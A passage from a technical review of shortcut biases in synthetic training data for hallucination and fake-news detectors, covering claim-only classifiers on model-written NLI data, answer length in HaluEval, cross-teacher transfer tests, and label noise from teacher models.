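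They then trained claim-only classifiers, built on the language model BERT, on each model's claims and on the human ones. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study, give the accuracy for every combination of training and test data:

| Classifier trained on claims by | Tested on people's claims | Tested on Llama-2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
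|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

When the training and test claims had the same author, the classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' claims and 72% on claims written by people. Wording alone predicted the label most reliably for GPT-4's claims, although GPT-4 is the strongest of the three models.

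To see where the clues were, Proebsting and Poliak computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, how often a claim containing the word has that label:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

They called a word a give-away if this share was at least 0.8 for some label, and ranked the give-aways by frequency, because a rare word doesn't help a classifier much. GPT-4's top two for contradiction were "swimming" (share 0.92, frequency 16,281) and "pool" (share 0.91, frequency 14,638). GPT-4 often reused one claim that contradicts almost any photo taken on dry land. For example, given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that two women are swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions.

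In the log-odds model, "swimming" is a very strong clue that the label is contradiction. With three equally common labels, the odds of a contradiction start at 1 to 2. When the word appears, they become 0.92 to 0.08, or 11.5 to 1, so the word multiplies the odds by 23. The formal phrase in the earlier worked example multiplied them by only 4. A classifier that learned these odds from GPT-4's data would need strong evidence from the source to classify a true claim about swimmers correctly.

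People had the same idea as GPT-4 but used it much less uniformly. The most frequent word that signaled contradiction in their claims was "sleeping", with a frequency of 1,747. Classifiers given only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each language model's claims, but on the human-written claims they did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Some of that difference comes from the procedure. Many workers wrote SNLI, each with their own habits, while a single model wrote each synthetic set. The workers also had instructions not to reuse the same sentence. The models couldn't have followed such an instruction, because each request contained only one caption and none of the model's earlier claims. A teacher given its earlier claims might have written about swimming pools less often.

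Other clues came from the prompt. "Outdoors", from the example of a true sentence, is a give-away for true claims in all three synthetic sets. In Mistral's data, "There" is also a give-away for true claims, with a share of 0.99 and a frequency of 16,707. "Catch", from the example's description of puppies running to catch a stick, marks Llama-2's possible claims, and "couch" marks Mistral's false ones. "Couch" is also a give-away in the human data, but with a frequency of 477, compared with 2,330 in Mistral's. A developer can remove clues like these by changing the example or using many different ones. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so their study can't show how many of the clues would disappear. "Swimming" and "pool" would probably remain, since neither word is in the example.

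The classifiers also worked on claims by models they hadn't trained on, scoring between 68% and 81%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The models' claims must therefore have some give-aways in common. The lists of words suggest that the models' true claims are more alike than their false ones. For true claims, all the models make the caption vaguer, and "person" and "outdoors" recur. False claims often describe people swimming when GPT-4 writes them, people sitting on a bench when Mistral does, and celebrities signing autographs when Llama-2 does.

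The classifier trained on human-written claims did better on GPT-4's claims (88%) than on human-written ones (72%). GPT-4 apparently uses the same telltale wording as the crowd workers, but more consistently. Replacing human writers with a strong model can therefore strengthen an existing clue to the label.

These results are for unfiltered output, and natural language inference data differs from the data usually used to train detectors. SNLI's captions are short, and its writers could choose almost any false statement. A teacher model that has to insert one error into a faithful summary has less freedom and perhaps fewer chances to repeat itself.

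### The length of HaluEval's answers

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark closer to what detectors train on, and the clue to its labels is simpler. It took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, an existing question-answering dataset, and kept the right answers as the supported class. To create the wrong answers, ChatGPT was given the question, a relevant passage and the right answer. It wrote two wrong answers from two styles of prompt, then picked the more plausible one.

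In one printed example, the right answer is "Conservative" and the wrong one is "Labour Party". It is hard to tell which is right without looking it up, but most pairs are much easier. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) reports that the wrong answers average 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones.

A program could therefore call every answer of 25 characters or more a hallucination. It would correctly pass 90% of the right answers and catch 95% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of

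$$\frac{0.90+0.95}{2}=92.5\%$$

It would do this without reading the question, the passage or even the words of the answer.

Independent support for these figures is useful because Friel and Sanyal work for Galileo, which sells hallucination detection, and they give the figures to explain why they left HaluEval out of their own benchmark. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate detectors, plots HaluEval's answer lengths and also finds that the hallucinated answers are longer, though it gives no averages.

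Li and colleagues' prompt supports the same conclusion. They told ChatGPT that a wrong answer could have only "about 5 more words" than the right one. Five English words take up roughly 30 characters including spaces, which would bring a 14-character answer to about 44. The extra length they allowed would therefore account for more than half of the gap, and ChatGPT seems to have exceeded the limit as well.

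Friel and Sanyal describe the right answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, but Li and colleagues took them from HotpotQA. The gap in length therefore mostly reflects the difference between a chatbot's sentences and a quiz dataset's answers, which are often just a name or a number. It doesn't show that ChatGPT writes longer answers when it is wrong. This kind of mismatch arises whenever the teacher model writes only one of the two classes.

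Length does carry some information about real errors. For *The Illusion of Progress*, researchers had Llama 3.1 and Mistral models answer questions from three datasets as briefly as possible, and a GPT-4o mini judge marked the answers. Ranking the answers by length alone gave a ROC-AUC between 0.62 and 0.73, with longer answers more often wrong. These scores could have been inflated because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. But length still scored 0.67 in a run where Mistral refused only 2 of 3,842 questions.

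For a yes-or-no rule, ROC-AUC equals balanced accuracy, so the rule for HaluEval would score 0.925 on the same scale. A detector that learned about length from HaluEval would greatly overestimate a real tendency, and would be too likely to flag answers from any chatbot that writes in full sentences.

More recent data has similar gaps. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, with both answers in a pair sharing a question and a source. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of 28 words or more would catch every hallucination and pass at least half of the faithful answers, for a balanced accuracy of at least 75%. The presence of a digit is much less helpful, since 71% of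 the hallucinated answers and 67% of the faithful ones contain one.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an even higher figure for HaluEval, a ROC-AUC of 0.98, using a simple measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. In HaluEval, the right answer is the reference answer, so it always matches perfectly. The length rule is better evidence of a leak because it needs only the claim, while the overlap measure needs a reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have.

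### What a claim-only test can miss

A low score on the test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Some shortcuts involve both the claim and the source, so a classifier that never sees the source can't find them. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of true claims use only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of claims with each of the other two labels. If the three labels are equally common, a claim made entirely of the caption's words is true about 96% of the time (8.8 out of 9.2). A detector could learn to count shared words, and it would then accept the false claim about the sinking firetruck.

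Gender stereotypes in the synthetic inference data could have a similar effect. Proebsting and Poliak looked for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. GPT-4's false claims were unusually likely to contain "suits", "men", "meeting" and "business" when the caption mentioned women, and "bikini" when it mentioned a man. A model that sees both texts could learn that a combination such as "women" in the caption and "suits" in the claim suggests a false claim, even if neither word is suspicious on its own.

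A claim-only classifier can also score high for a legitimate reason, because some claims are false in almost any context and a classifier with general knowledge can reject them without seeing that context. Similarly, "animal" is a sign of a true claim in SNLI partly because a dog really is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues warn against deleting the examples that a claim-only classifier gets right, since this would remove some legitimate inferences and could create new clues. If every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the word would become a sign that a claim is *not* a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

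### Do models with both texts use the clues?

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that inference models that see both the source and the claim still rely heavily on clues in the claim. They tested three such models separately on the items that the claim-only classifier had got right (easy) and wrong (hard). The best model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

The gap is real, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because items with misleading wording may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual situations or debatable labels. The hard items are by definition the ones the claim-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that followed exactly the same clues would get none of them right. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must usually have used better clues.

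*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested this more directly by taking models trained on complete MultiNLI pairs and removing the source at test time. BERT and RoBERTa fell to about 35%, the same score as always giving the most common label. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network, still scored 45%. The researchers took this as a sign that the newer models don't use the clues in the wording.

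That may be too generous, because the models had never seen a claim without a source, and a blank source could push them towards one label. They would then score 35% whether or not they rely on wording when the source is present. Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment with edited sources avoids this problem, since the models always had two ordinary texts. It also found that models mostly follow the source.

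Li and colleagues asked eleven language models to judge whether answers in HaluEval were hallucinated. On the question-answering part, ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time and the best model, Claude 2, 69.8%. All eleven scored far below the 92.5% that answer length alone would have given. But these models were prompted and hadn't trained on HaluEval's labels, so they had no way to learn that long answers in this dataset are usually wrong. A detector trained on thousands of the pairs could learn this.

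### Rewording the news

The clearest evidence that a trained classifier uses a model's style comes from fake-news detection. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles and descriptions of fake news stories and had it write matching articles. Their larger dataset has 4,084 of these, 4,084 fake articles written by people, and 4,169 real articles written by people. They trained ten detectors, using two sizes of each of five language models. The detectors receive only the article, with no source to check it against.

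Every ChatGPT article in this data is fake, so a detector that recognises ChatGPT's style can label them all correctly without using any facts about the news. The detectors behaved as if they did this. On the larger dataset, they caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fake articles but only 56% to 78% of the fake articles written by humans. On a smaller political dataset, they caught at least 99% of ChatGPT's and 30% to 68% of the human-written ones.

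These results could also mean that ChatGPT's stories were less believable. To test this, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase genuine news articles written by people and ran the detectors on both versions. The detectors did much worse on the paraphrases, labeling many of them fake even though the stories were still true. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training data, the gap between human and machine text narrowed, as expected if style had caused the errors.

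Paraphrasing can introduce mistakes, so a few of the reworded articles may have been false. But these mistakes could explain a big drop in accuracy only if ChatGPT had made a large share of the articles false.

Su and colleagues also tried to make the fake articles hard to spot. They compared ChatGPT's text with human fake news using MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other. Text from a naive prompt scored 3.1% and 1.2% on the two datasets, and a more careful prompt raised the score to about 72% on both. The detectors still caught nearly all of ChatGPT's articles, so a classifier can easily tell two kinds of text apart even when they score fairly high on a general measure of similarity.

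A factuality detector can compare the claim with the source, which the fake-news detectors could not do. The fake-news result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm a style clue can do than to a prediction of the harm it will do to source-based detectors.

### Evidence from detectors that see a source

There is less evidence on source-based detectors, and most of it is indirect. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) describes a classifier for chatbot answers that draw on a network of facts. One input measures how well the answer matches the retrieved facts, and another comes from the answering model's attention patterns. The rest are surface features that the designers chose to include, such as the number of commas and question marks. Alone, the match with the facts gave a ROC-AUC of 0.63, and the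 attention patterns gave 0.55 for one answering model and 0.51 for another. With all the inputs, the scores were 0.83 and 0.85.

Some of that improvement comes from combining the first two inputs, but the surface features added more. Commas can't show whether a fact supports an answer, but they may well be more common in this chatbot's wrong answers, for example if the chatbot uses more of them when it gives long, rambling answers. The detector could then lose accuracy when someone changes the chatbot or asks it to write differently.

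*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives an idea of how much a good detector can gain without checking any claims. The researchers tested on RAGTruth, whose errors are natural. Some tasks and answering models in RAGTruth produce more hallucinations than others, so a detector improves its overall ranking of the answers just by recognising the kind of text. Their best detector scored 0.924 on all the answers together but averaged 0.901 across the individual tasks. A simpler version scored 0.894 and 0.859.

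Recognising the task added perhaps two to four points, and most of the performance remained without it. But averaging by task doesn't remove the differences between answering models within a task. Scoring each combination of task and model separately would be stricter and would take only a few lines of code, though some groups might contain too few hallucinations for a stable score.

### A rewording test for factuality detectors

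None of these studies rewords claims for a source-based detector while keeping the source and the label fixed. A researcher could easily adapt Su and colleagues' method to do this. The researcher would start with supported and unsupported claims whose labels people have checked, rewrite each one in the teacher's style, and confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. The detector would then score both versions against the same source.

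Counting changed verdicts would miss shifts too small to cross the threshold, so the change in log-odds is a better measure. If the detector gives the original a probability *p* of being supported and the reworded version *p′*, the change is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the log-odds model, both versions have the same prior and evidence, so their log-odds differ only by the weight of the style. For the formal phrase in the earlier example, this difference would be log 4, a factor of 4 in the odds.

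The researcher could compare that number with the one in the training data. If a phrase has a factor of 23 in the claim-only counts but only 1.2 in the rewording test, the detector makes little use of an obvious clue. If both are near 23, it has fully learned the teacher's habit. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, so it would be worth reporting the change separately for claims with strong and weak evidence.

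The test also needs a control, since any paraphrase might lower a detector's confidence a little. Rewording the same claims in a style that favours neither label would show how large that effect is. A style bias should move the scores of both supported and unsupported claims towards the label that the style went with in training. If rewording instead moves both towards 50%, the new versions are probably just harder to match with the source.

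## Training on one teacher's text and testing on another's

A cross-teacher test is cruder than a rewording test, but it needs no hand-checked rewrites. A researcher trains a detector on one teacher's examples, then tests it on examples that another teacher made with the same procedure. If the detector has learned the first teacher's habits, it should do worse on the second teacher's text.

### What a drop in score means

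A detector can also do worse because the second teacher's errors are harder to spot. Write *F(A,B)* for the score of a detector trained on teacher A's data and tested on teacher B's. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$F(A,A)-F(A,B)=[F(A,A)-F(B,B)]+[F(B,B)-F(A,B)]$$

The first bracket compares two detectors, each on its own teacher's text, and is positive if B's examples are harder. The second compares two detectors on the same test set. This second difference is the transfer gap, the only part that reflects what a detector learned from A rather than B. To measure it, researchers also have to train a detector on B's data. If they do this for every teacher, the differences in difficulty cancel out of the average drop, because each teacher's text is used equally often as familiar and unfamiliar test data.

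A detector trained on teacher A's text can perform worse on teacher B's because of A's style, its choice of errors or its labelling mistakes. A habit that both teachers share can't cause this drop, because it predicts the label equally well in both datasets.

### Six teachers and three sets of conversations

Xie and colleagues used six teacher models, two each from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each wrote hallucinated replies for three dialogue datasets: OpenDialKG, in which crowd workers chat about films, books, sport and music; ReDial, a set of film recommendations; and SalesBot, whose conversations are machine-generated. Every combination of teacher and dataset had 1,000 good replies and 3,000 hallucinated ones. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 70% of each set and kept 20% for testing.

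The detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on their own teacher's replies and 0.846 on the other teachers' replies. All six teachers supplied both training and test data, so the average drop of 0.092 comes from switching teachers, not from harder test sets. Each detector's scores also varied widely across the unfamiliar teachers, with an average standard deviation of 0.095.

The published scores also make it possible to work out the transfer cost for each teacher. These figures are averages over the three datasets:

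| Training teacher | F1 on its own test set | F1 on the other five test sets | F1 of those five teachers' own detectors | Transfer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.985 | 0.708 | 0.929 | 0.221 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 | 0.094 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.844 | 0.934 | 0.090 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.940 | 0.854 | 0.938 | 0.084 |
| Mixtral-Large | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.037 |
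| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.884 | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.028 |

The detector trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's text scored 0.028 lower on other teachers' test sets than detectors trained on those teachers' own text. Without the correction, this gap would be hidden, because those test sets were easier and the Sonnet detector scored higher on them than on Sonnet's text.

The detector trained on Llama 2 13B's hallucinations had the easiest time catching its own teacher's hallucinations, but it transferred worst to other teachers'. On OpenDialKG, its F1 fell from 0.977 on Llama 2 13B's hallucinations to 0.651 on the others. The good replies come from the same dataset whichever teacher writes the hallucinations, so most of the drop probably comes from missed hallucinations. If a detector never flags a good reply and catches a share *r* of the hallucinations, its F1 is 2*r*/(1+*r*). The drop would then mean that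 the detector caught about 95% of Llama 2 13B's hallucinations but only 48% of the others.

The log-odds model predicts this result when a detector treats a teacher's mannerisms as evidence against a reply and is then tested on hallucinations without them. But Llama 2 13B may just have written cruder errors, which would also be easy to catch and would prepare a detector poorly for subtler ones. In all three families, the larger or stronger model had the smaller transfer gap, which fits either explanation.

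The drop in F1 is more informative than the 0.846 itself, which is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the class balance. If the test sets kept three hallucinations for every good reply, a classifier that flagged every reply would score 0.857. With balanced classes, it would score 0.667.

### When one kind of error is missing

Xie and colleagues also kept the teacher the same, left one of the three error types out of training, and tested the detectors on that type.

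| Missing type | OpenDialKG | ReDial | SalesBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent entity | 0.858 → 0.451 | 0.849 → 0.719 | 0.932 → 0.751 |
| Nonsensical reply | 0.932 → 0.932 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.978 → 0.975 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.947 → 0.931 | 0.975 → 0.951 | 0.987 → 0.977 |

Leaving out nonsensical or irrelevant replies made almost no difference, probably because the two are so alike that a detector trained on one also learns to catch the other. Entity errors are different. In the researchers' example, someone asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". The good reply says that Chris Brown sings it and that the speaker isn't sure of the meaning. The hallucinated reply changes only the singer's name, to LeBron James, so a detector that has learned to notice off-topic replies has few clues that it is wrong.

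For OpenDialKG, the drop of 0.407 on entity errors is almost four times the average drop from changing the teacher (0.107). So the choice of error types can matter more than the choice of teacher, though it doesn't always. Averaged over all three error types and datasets, leaving the tested type out of training lowered F1 from about 0.94 to 0.85, nearly the same drop as from an unfamiliar teacher.

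The result is also some evidence against the idea that these detectors only recognise a teacher's style. Llama 2 13B wrote both the training and the test hallucinations for its detector, yet leaving entity errors out of the training data cut the detector's F1 on them from 0.982 to 0.261 on OpenDialKG. A detector that flagged anything in Llama's style should have kept catching them. It might still have missed them if Llama copied the human reply and changed only the name, since the reply would then contain very little of Llama's style.

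Some of the differences between teachers in this experiment may be chance variation between training runs. On ReDial, leaving entity errors out of the training data raised the F1 of Claude 3 Sonnet's detector on those errors from 0.533 to 0.731, and it is hard to see why less relevant training data would help that much.

### Errors edited into peer reviews

A more recent cross-teacher test had a very different result. *HalluPeer*, published in September 2026, is built from 38,063 human-written reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Qwen3-32B inserted errors into individual sentences, using a list of 205 narrow error types, such as replacing the year of a citation. A program first checked which types could apply to each sentence, because a number can be changed only in a sentence that contains one.

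Qwen3-32B then followed an instruction to rewrite the sentence with the error in it. Next, it compared the two versions, and the pipeline discarded the rewrite if the meaning was the same. The model didn't see the paper under review at either step, so the label "hallucinated" means that the edit changed the meaning of what the reviewer wrote, which usually, but not always, makes the sentence false.

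For the cross-teacher test, the researchers made new test sets with Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, keeping the error types and the procedure. The detector was another copy of Qwen3-32B, which they had trained only on Qwen's errors. Its F1 scores for whole reviews and for single sentences were:

| Errors written by | NeurIPS reviews | NeurIPS sentences | ICLR reviews | ICLR sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
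| Qwen3-32B | 0.898 | 0.911 | 0.891 | 0.936 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.878 | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.931 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.942 |

The detector's score fell by at most 0.02 on Mistral's errors and rose by up to 0.019 on Llama's. Recall on the reviews that Mistral had altered fell from 0.846 to 0.812 for NeurIPS and from 0.883 to 0.839 for ICLR. F1 fell more, by up to 0.059, on the related task of naming the type of error in a sentence. But detection hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that their detector doesn't merely exploit "spurious lexical artifacts or stylistic tics".

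No detectors were trained on Mistral's or Llama's errors, so the loss from transfer is unknown. Llama's errors were probably easier to detect, which could hide a small loss. For example, Qwen's detector scored 0.917 on Llama's NeurIPS errors. If a detector trained on those errors would have scored 0.95, transfer lowered the score by 0.033, despite the apparent gain. The loss can't be as large as Llama 2 13B's, however, because a perfect score would be only 0.083 higher.

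### Why transfer was better for the reviews

The two experiments differ in several ways, including how much the teachers wrote. Xie and colleagues' teachers wrote whole replies, which left plenty of room for a distinctive style, while HalluPeer's teachers changed part of a human sentence. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares human text, machine text and machine-edited human text on the same set of features, and finds a consistent footprint in the machine text but not in the edited text. A detector trained on edited text may therefore have less of a footprint to learn.

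HalluPeer's instructions also left its teachers less choice. It used 205 narrow error types, and two models told to change a citation year will make much the same edit. Xie and colleagues gave three broad descriptions, and models can follow an instruction like "write a response that is disconnected with the context" in many different ways. Some of the apparent difference in style between their teachers may come from how each model interpreted the instructions.

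The size of the detector could matter too. Qwen3-32B has far more parameters than RoBERTa and could already do part of the task without training, with a sentence-level F1 of about 0.70 on both conferences. RoBERTa had to learn the whole task from 2,800 examples, so it may have relied more on whatever separated the classes most easily. The researchers ran only the largest detector on the Mistral and Llama test sets. Running HalluPeer's trained detectors with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same sets would show whether size matters.

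Newer teachers may also be more alike, or write subtler errors. The small drops in transfer performance for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral-Large suggest this, but no study has compared old and new teachers using the same recipe and detector. The narrower task seems the most likely main reason, because it limits both the style and the choice of errors, but this is a guess.

### A detector of machine editing would also pass

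Humans wrote all of HalluPeer's clean sentences, and language models edited all of its hallucinated ones. This is a bigger problem for its conclusion than the missing detectors. If machine editing leaves any general trace, a detector can use it to correctly label the sentences edited by Qwen, Mistral and Llama without checking any facts.

Suppose signs of machine editing multiply a detector's odds of "unsupported" by 10, and signs of Qwen multiply them by another 2. For a claim whose content is neutral, the odds are 20 to 1 if Qwen wrote the error and 10 to 1 if Mistral did, so the detector catches both and seems to transfer perfectly. If a human reviewer made the same error, the odds are even. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to polish a correct sentence whose content favours "supported" by 3 to 1, the detector's odds of "unsupported" are 10 to 3, and it flags the sentence.

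Language models share a common style when they write whole texts. *LLMTrace* (2025) tested this on detectors that only have to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It reports that leaving every model of one family out of training changed the F1 on that family's text very little, from 0.839 to 0.828 for DeepSeek, 0.811 to 0.809 for Mistral and 0.872 to 0.877 for Llama. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers recognised text from five models it had not been trained on, with a ROC-AUC of 0.976 to 0.993. The give-away words that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral shared in the inference data fit this pattern.

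Edits of a few words are harder to recognise. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) tested two AI-text detectors on ICLR 2021 reviews that a language model had edited, the same kind of text as HalluPeer's. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm per thousand human reviews, the detectors flagged at most 2.5% of the reviews with minimal to extensive edits. At the maximum level of editing, one detector flagged 60.8% and the other 9.2%.

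That doesn't rule out the possibility that HalluPeer's detector learned to recognise machine editing. The threshold was very strict, and both tools were built to find text written entirely by a machine, whereas HalluPeer's detector trained on edited sentences alongside human ones. *MixDetect* (2026), which is closer to HalluPeer's situation, aligned original texts with AI-edited versions to mark which words had changed, and trained a model on the marks. The model can locate edited words without seeing the original, and its scores for whole texts remain useful on unfamiliar generators. So a model can learn to recognise machine editing from suitable training data, and HalluPeer's data is suitable.

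It is unclear how much of this the HalluPeer detector learned. In a separate test, it also caught all 20 genuine reviewer errors, though with many false alarms, and machine editing can't explain those catches. However, the researchers cut off training inputs at 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than most conference papers, so the detector can't have checked every claim against a full paper. Even the untrained Qwen3-32B gained little from better evidence. With example judgements in its prompt, it scored 0.73 on NeurIPS sentences when given the whole paper and 0.74 when given selected passages, including when an "oracle" chose them. Testing the trained detector on claims alone would help show how much it uses the paper, if at all.

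### A detector that passed and had learned the wrong thing

The objection has empirical support. Xie and colleagues repeated their experiment with five error types proposed by a language model instead of the three they had written themselves. On OpenDialKG, the new detectors averaged 0.998 on their own teachers' replies and 0.988 on other teachers'. By HalluPeer's reasoning, the detectors had learned almost nothing specific to a teacher.

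When tested on other conversations, the same detectors had an average F1 of 0.667 on SalesBot for each of the five error types, and 0.669 on ReDial. A detector that flags every reply scores 0.667 when half of the replies are good. The OpenDialKG detectors had apparently learned what that dataset's human replies look like, and flagged everything else as a hallucination. Testing on another teacher's text couldn't reveal this, because the good replies in that test still came from OpenDialKG.

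This didn't happen to every detector. Those trained on ReDial with the same five error types scored between 0.924 and 0.977 on the other two datasets. With the three original types, the OpenDialKG detectors scored 0.887 on ReDial and 0.863 on SalesBot. But a cross-teacher score of 0.988 didn't show which detectors had learned something useful.

### Tests in which models write both classes

The problem does not arise if supported and unsupported text come from the same models, as in recipes that use ordinary model output. These models are not teachers in the sense of writing errors on request, but the question is still whether a detector trained on one model's text works on another's.

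Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, in which four other models had marked the incorrect passages. The detector, which has 8 billion parameters, scored a token-level F1 of 64.6 out of 100 on new solutions by GPT-4o-mini. It also worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but scored only 41.4 on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

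About 22 points of that 23-point fall seem to reflect difficulty rather than dependence on GPT-4o-mini's style. When the researchers added Gemini's solutions to the training data, along with some computer code, the score on Gemini's mathematics rose only to 42.5. If unfamiliar style had been the main problem, training on Gemini's text should have raised it much more. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, or the models that labeled them may have given conflicting labels more often. The added data did help where the detector had lacked training, raising its score on one set of Gemini's programming solutions from 22.4 to 68.2.

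*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also finds that detection difficulty varies with the model that wrote the text. Its detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes on five models' text and tested each on all five. The probes transferred well, and all did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a small detector doesn't know, so the detector can't tell them from made-up ones.

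*Grounding Probes* has the best of these tests for source-based detection, because people labelled the errors. It uses RAGTruth's answers from six models, and its probe reads the activity of a separate model as it processes the source, the question and the answer. Leaving one of the six answering models out of training lowered ROC-AUC by at most about 0.02, even when the researchers kept the test questions out of training. Recognising machine text couldn't have helped, since machines wrote all the answers. The result suggests that a detector trained on several models' natural errors needn't depend much on which models they were. It is weaker evidence about training on a single model, because that model's text can't show which features vary between models.

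By contrast, *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one model typically fail on an unseen one. The disagreement may come from differences in the detectors' inputs. Many hallucination probes use the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, so a new model changes the input even if the text stays the same. *CHORD* looks for signals that hold across models with different architectures and sizes, which suggests that it studies such probes. A detector that uses only the text, or that always processes it with the same separate model, avoids this problem.

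### Adding human-written errors

Cross-teacher tests rarely include errors that people wrote, but fake-news detection is an exception because human-written falsehoods are easy to find. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) describes training classifiers on different mixtures of real and synthetic fake news. More synthetic news improved results on mixed test sets by up to 16.6%. On test sets with only non-synthetic fake news, training with synthetic data lowered performance by 7.1% on average. The one exception was a 1.1% gain in F1 for BERT models when synthetic items made up 10% of the data.

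A test set written by another language model probably wouldn't have shown this loss, as the mixed test sets didn't. The synthetic stories may differ from the real ones in subject and kind of falsehood as well as style, so the loss can't be attributed to style alone. If synthetic stories replaced real ones in training, having fewer real examples could also explain part of the loss.

For source-based detectors, the useful design is a table with four cells:

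| | Supported by the source | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's wording** | In HalluPeer's training data | Missing |
| **A model's edit** | Missing | In HalluPeer's training data |

A detector that checks facts and one that recognises machine editing give the same answers in the two filled cells, however many teachers are used, and opposite answers in the two missing ones. The rewrites that HalluPeer's pipeline discards because they keep the original meaning are candidates for the supported edits, and the models could supply more by harmlessly rewording the same sentences. People could fill the other missing cell by following the same 205 instructions to insert errors, which would keep the error types the same without machine editing.

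## Whether the teacher's mistakes become the detector's mistakes

A teacher can pass on wrong labels as well as its style and its choice of errors. It may write a claim that doesn't match the label it was given, or misjudge a text that another model wrote. A detector is trained on both kinds of mistake, though it won't necessarily repeat them.

### Claims that don't match their labels

Before training their claim-only classifiers, Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample of the labels by hand. They read the three claims that each writer had produced for each of 100 photo captions. The table shows how often they agreed with the label.

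| Claims written by | Definitely true | Possibly true | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral | 70% | 91% | 90% |
| PaLM 2 | 62% | 90% | 79% |

Every writer did worst on the true claims, probably because every detail of a true claim has to follow from the caption, while almost any change of scene makes a claim false. The faithful rewrites that Zhang and colleagues got from GPT-4 had the same problem. But GPT-4 was only 3 points behind the crowd workers, a gap that could easily be chance in samples of 100. Some of the disagreement may also come from how strictly the researchers interpreted "definitely true".

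Suppose a developer uses 1,000 of GPT-4's true claims as the supported class and 1,000 of its false ones as the unsupported class. About 160 of the "supported" claims are not supported. The data then contains 1,160 unsupported claims, and the share with the wrong label is

$$\alpha=\frac{160}{1160}\approx 0.14$$

Write *p* for the true probability that a claim is supported, and *q* for the probability that its label says so. If the mistakes fall evenly on the unsupported claims, then

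$$q=p+\alpha(1-p)$$

A detector that fits the labels perfectly learns *q*, not *p*. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it calls a claim supported once *p* passes

$$\frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\approx 0.42$$

The detector therefore passes some claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported. Based on the sample of 100, GPT-4's true accuracy on these claims could be anywhere from about 76% to 90%, which would put the effective cut-off between 0.38 and 0.45. Adding 1,000 of the "possibly true" claims to the unsupported class would dilute the mistakes and raise the cut-off to 0.46.

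If a share *β* of the supported claims also has the wrong label, the effective cut-off becomes (0.5 − *α*)/(1 − *α* − *β*). This is about 0.37 for Llama-2's claims and 0.28 for the GPT-4 rewrites that Zhang and colleagues checked, of which only 51 in 100 were faithful.

### Random and systematic errors

Purely random mistakes would do less harm. If the same share of labels were wrong in both classes, *q* would still equal 0.5 exactly where *p* does, and the detector could still learn the right boundary with more data.

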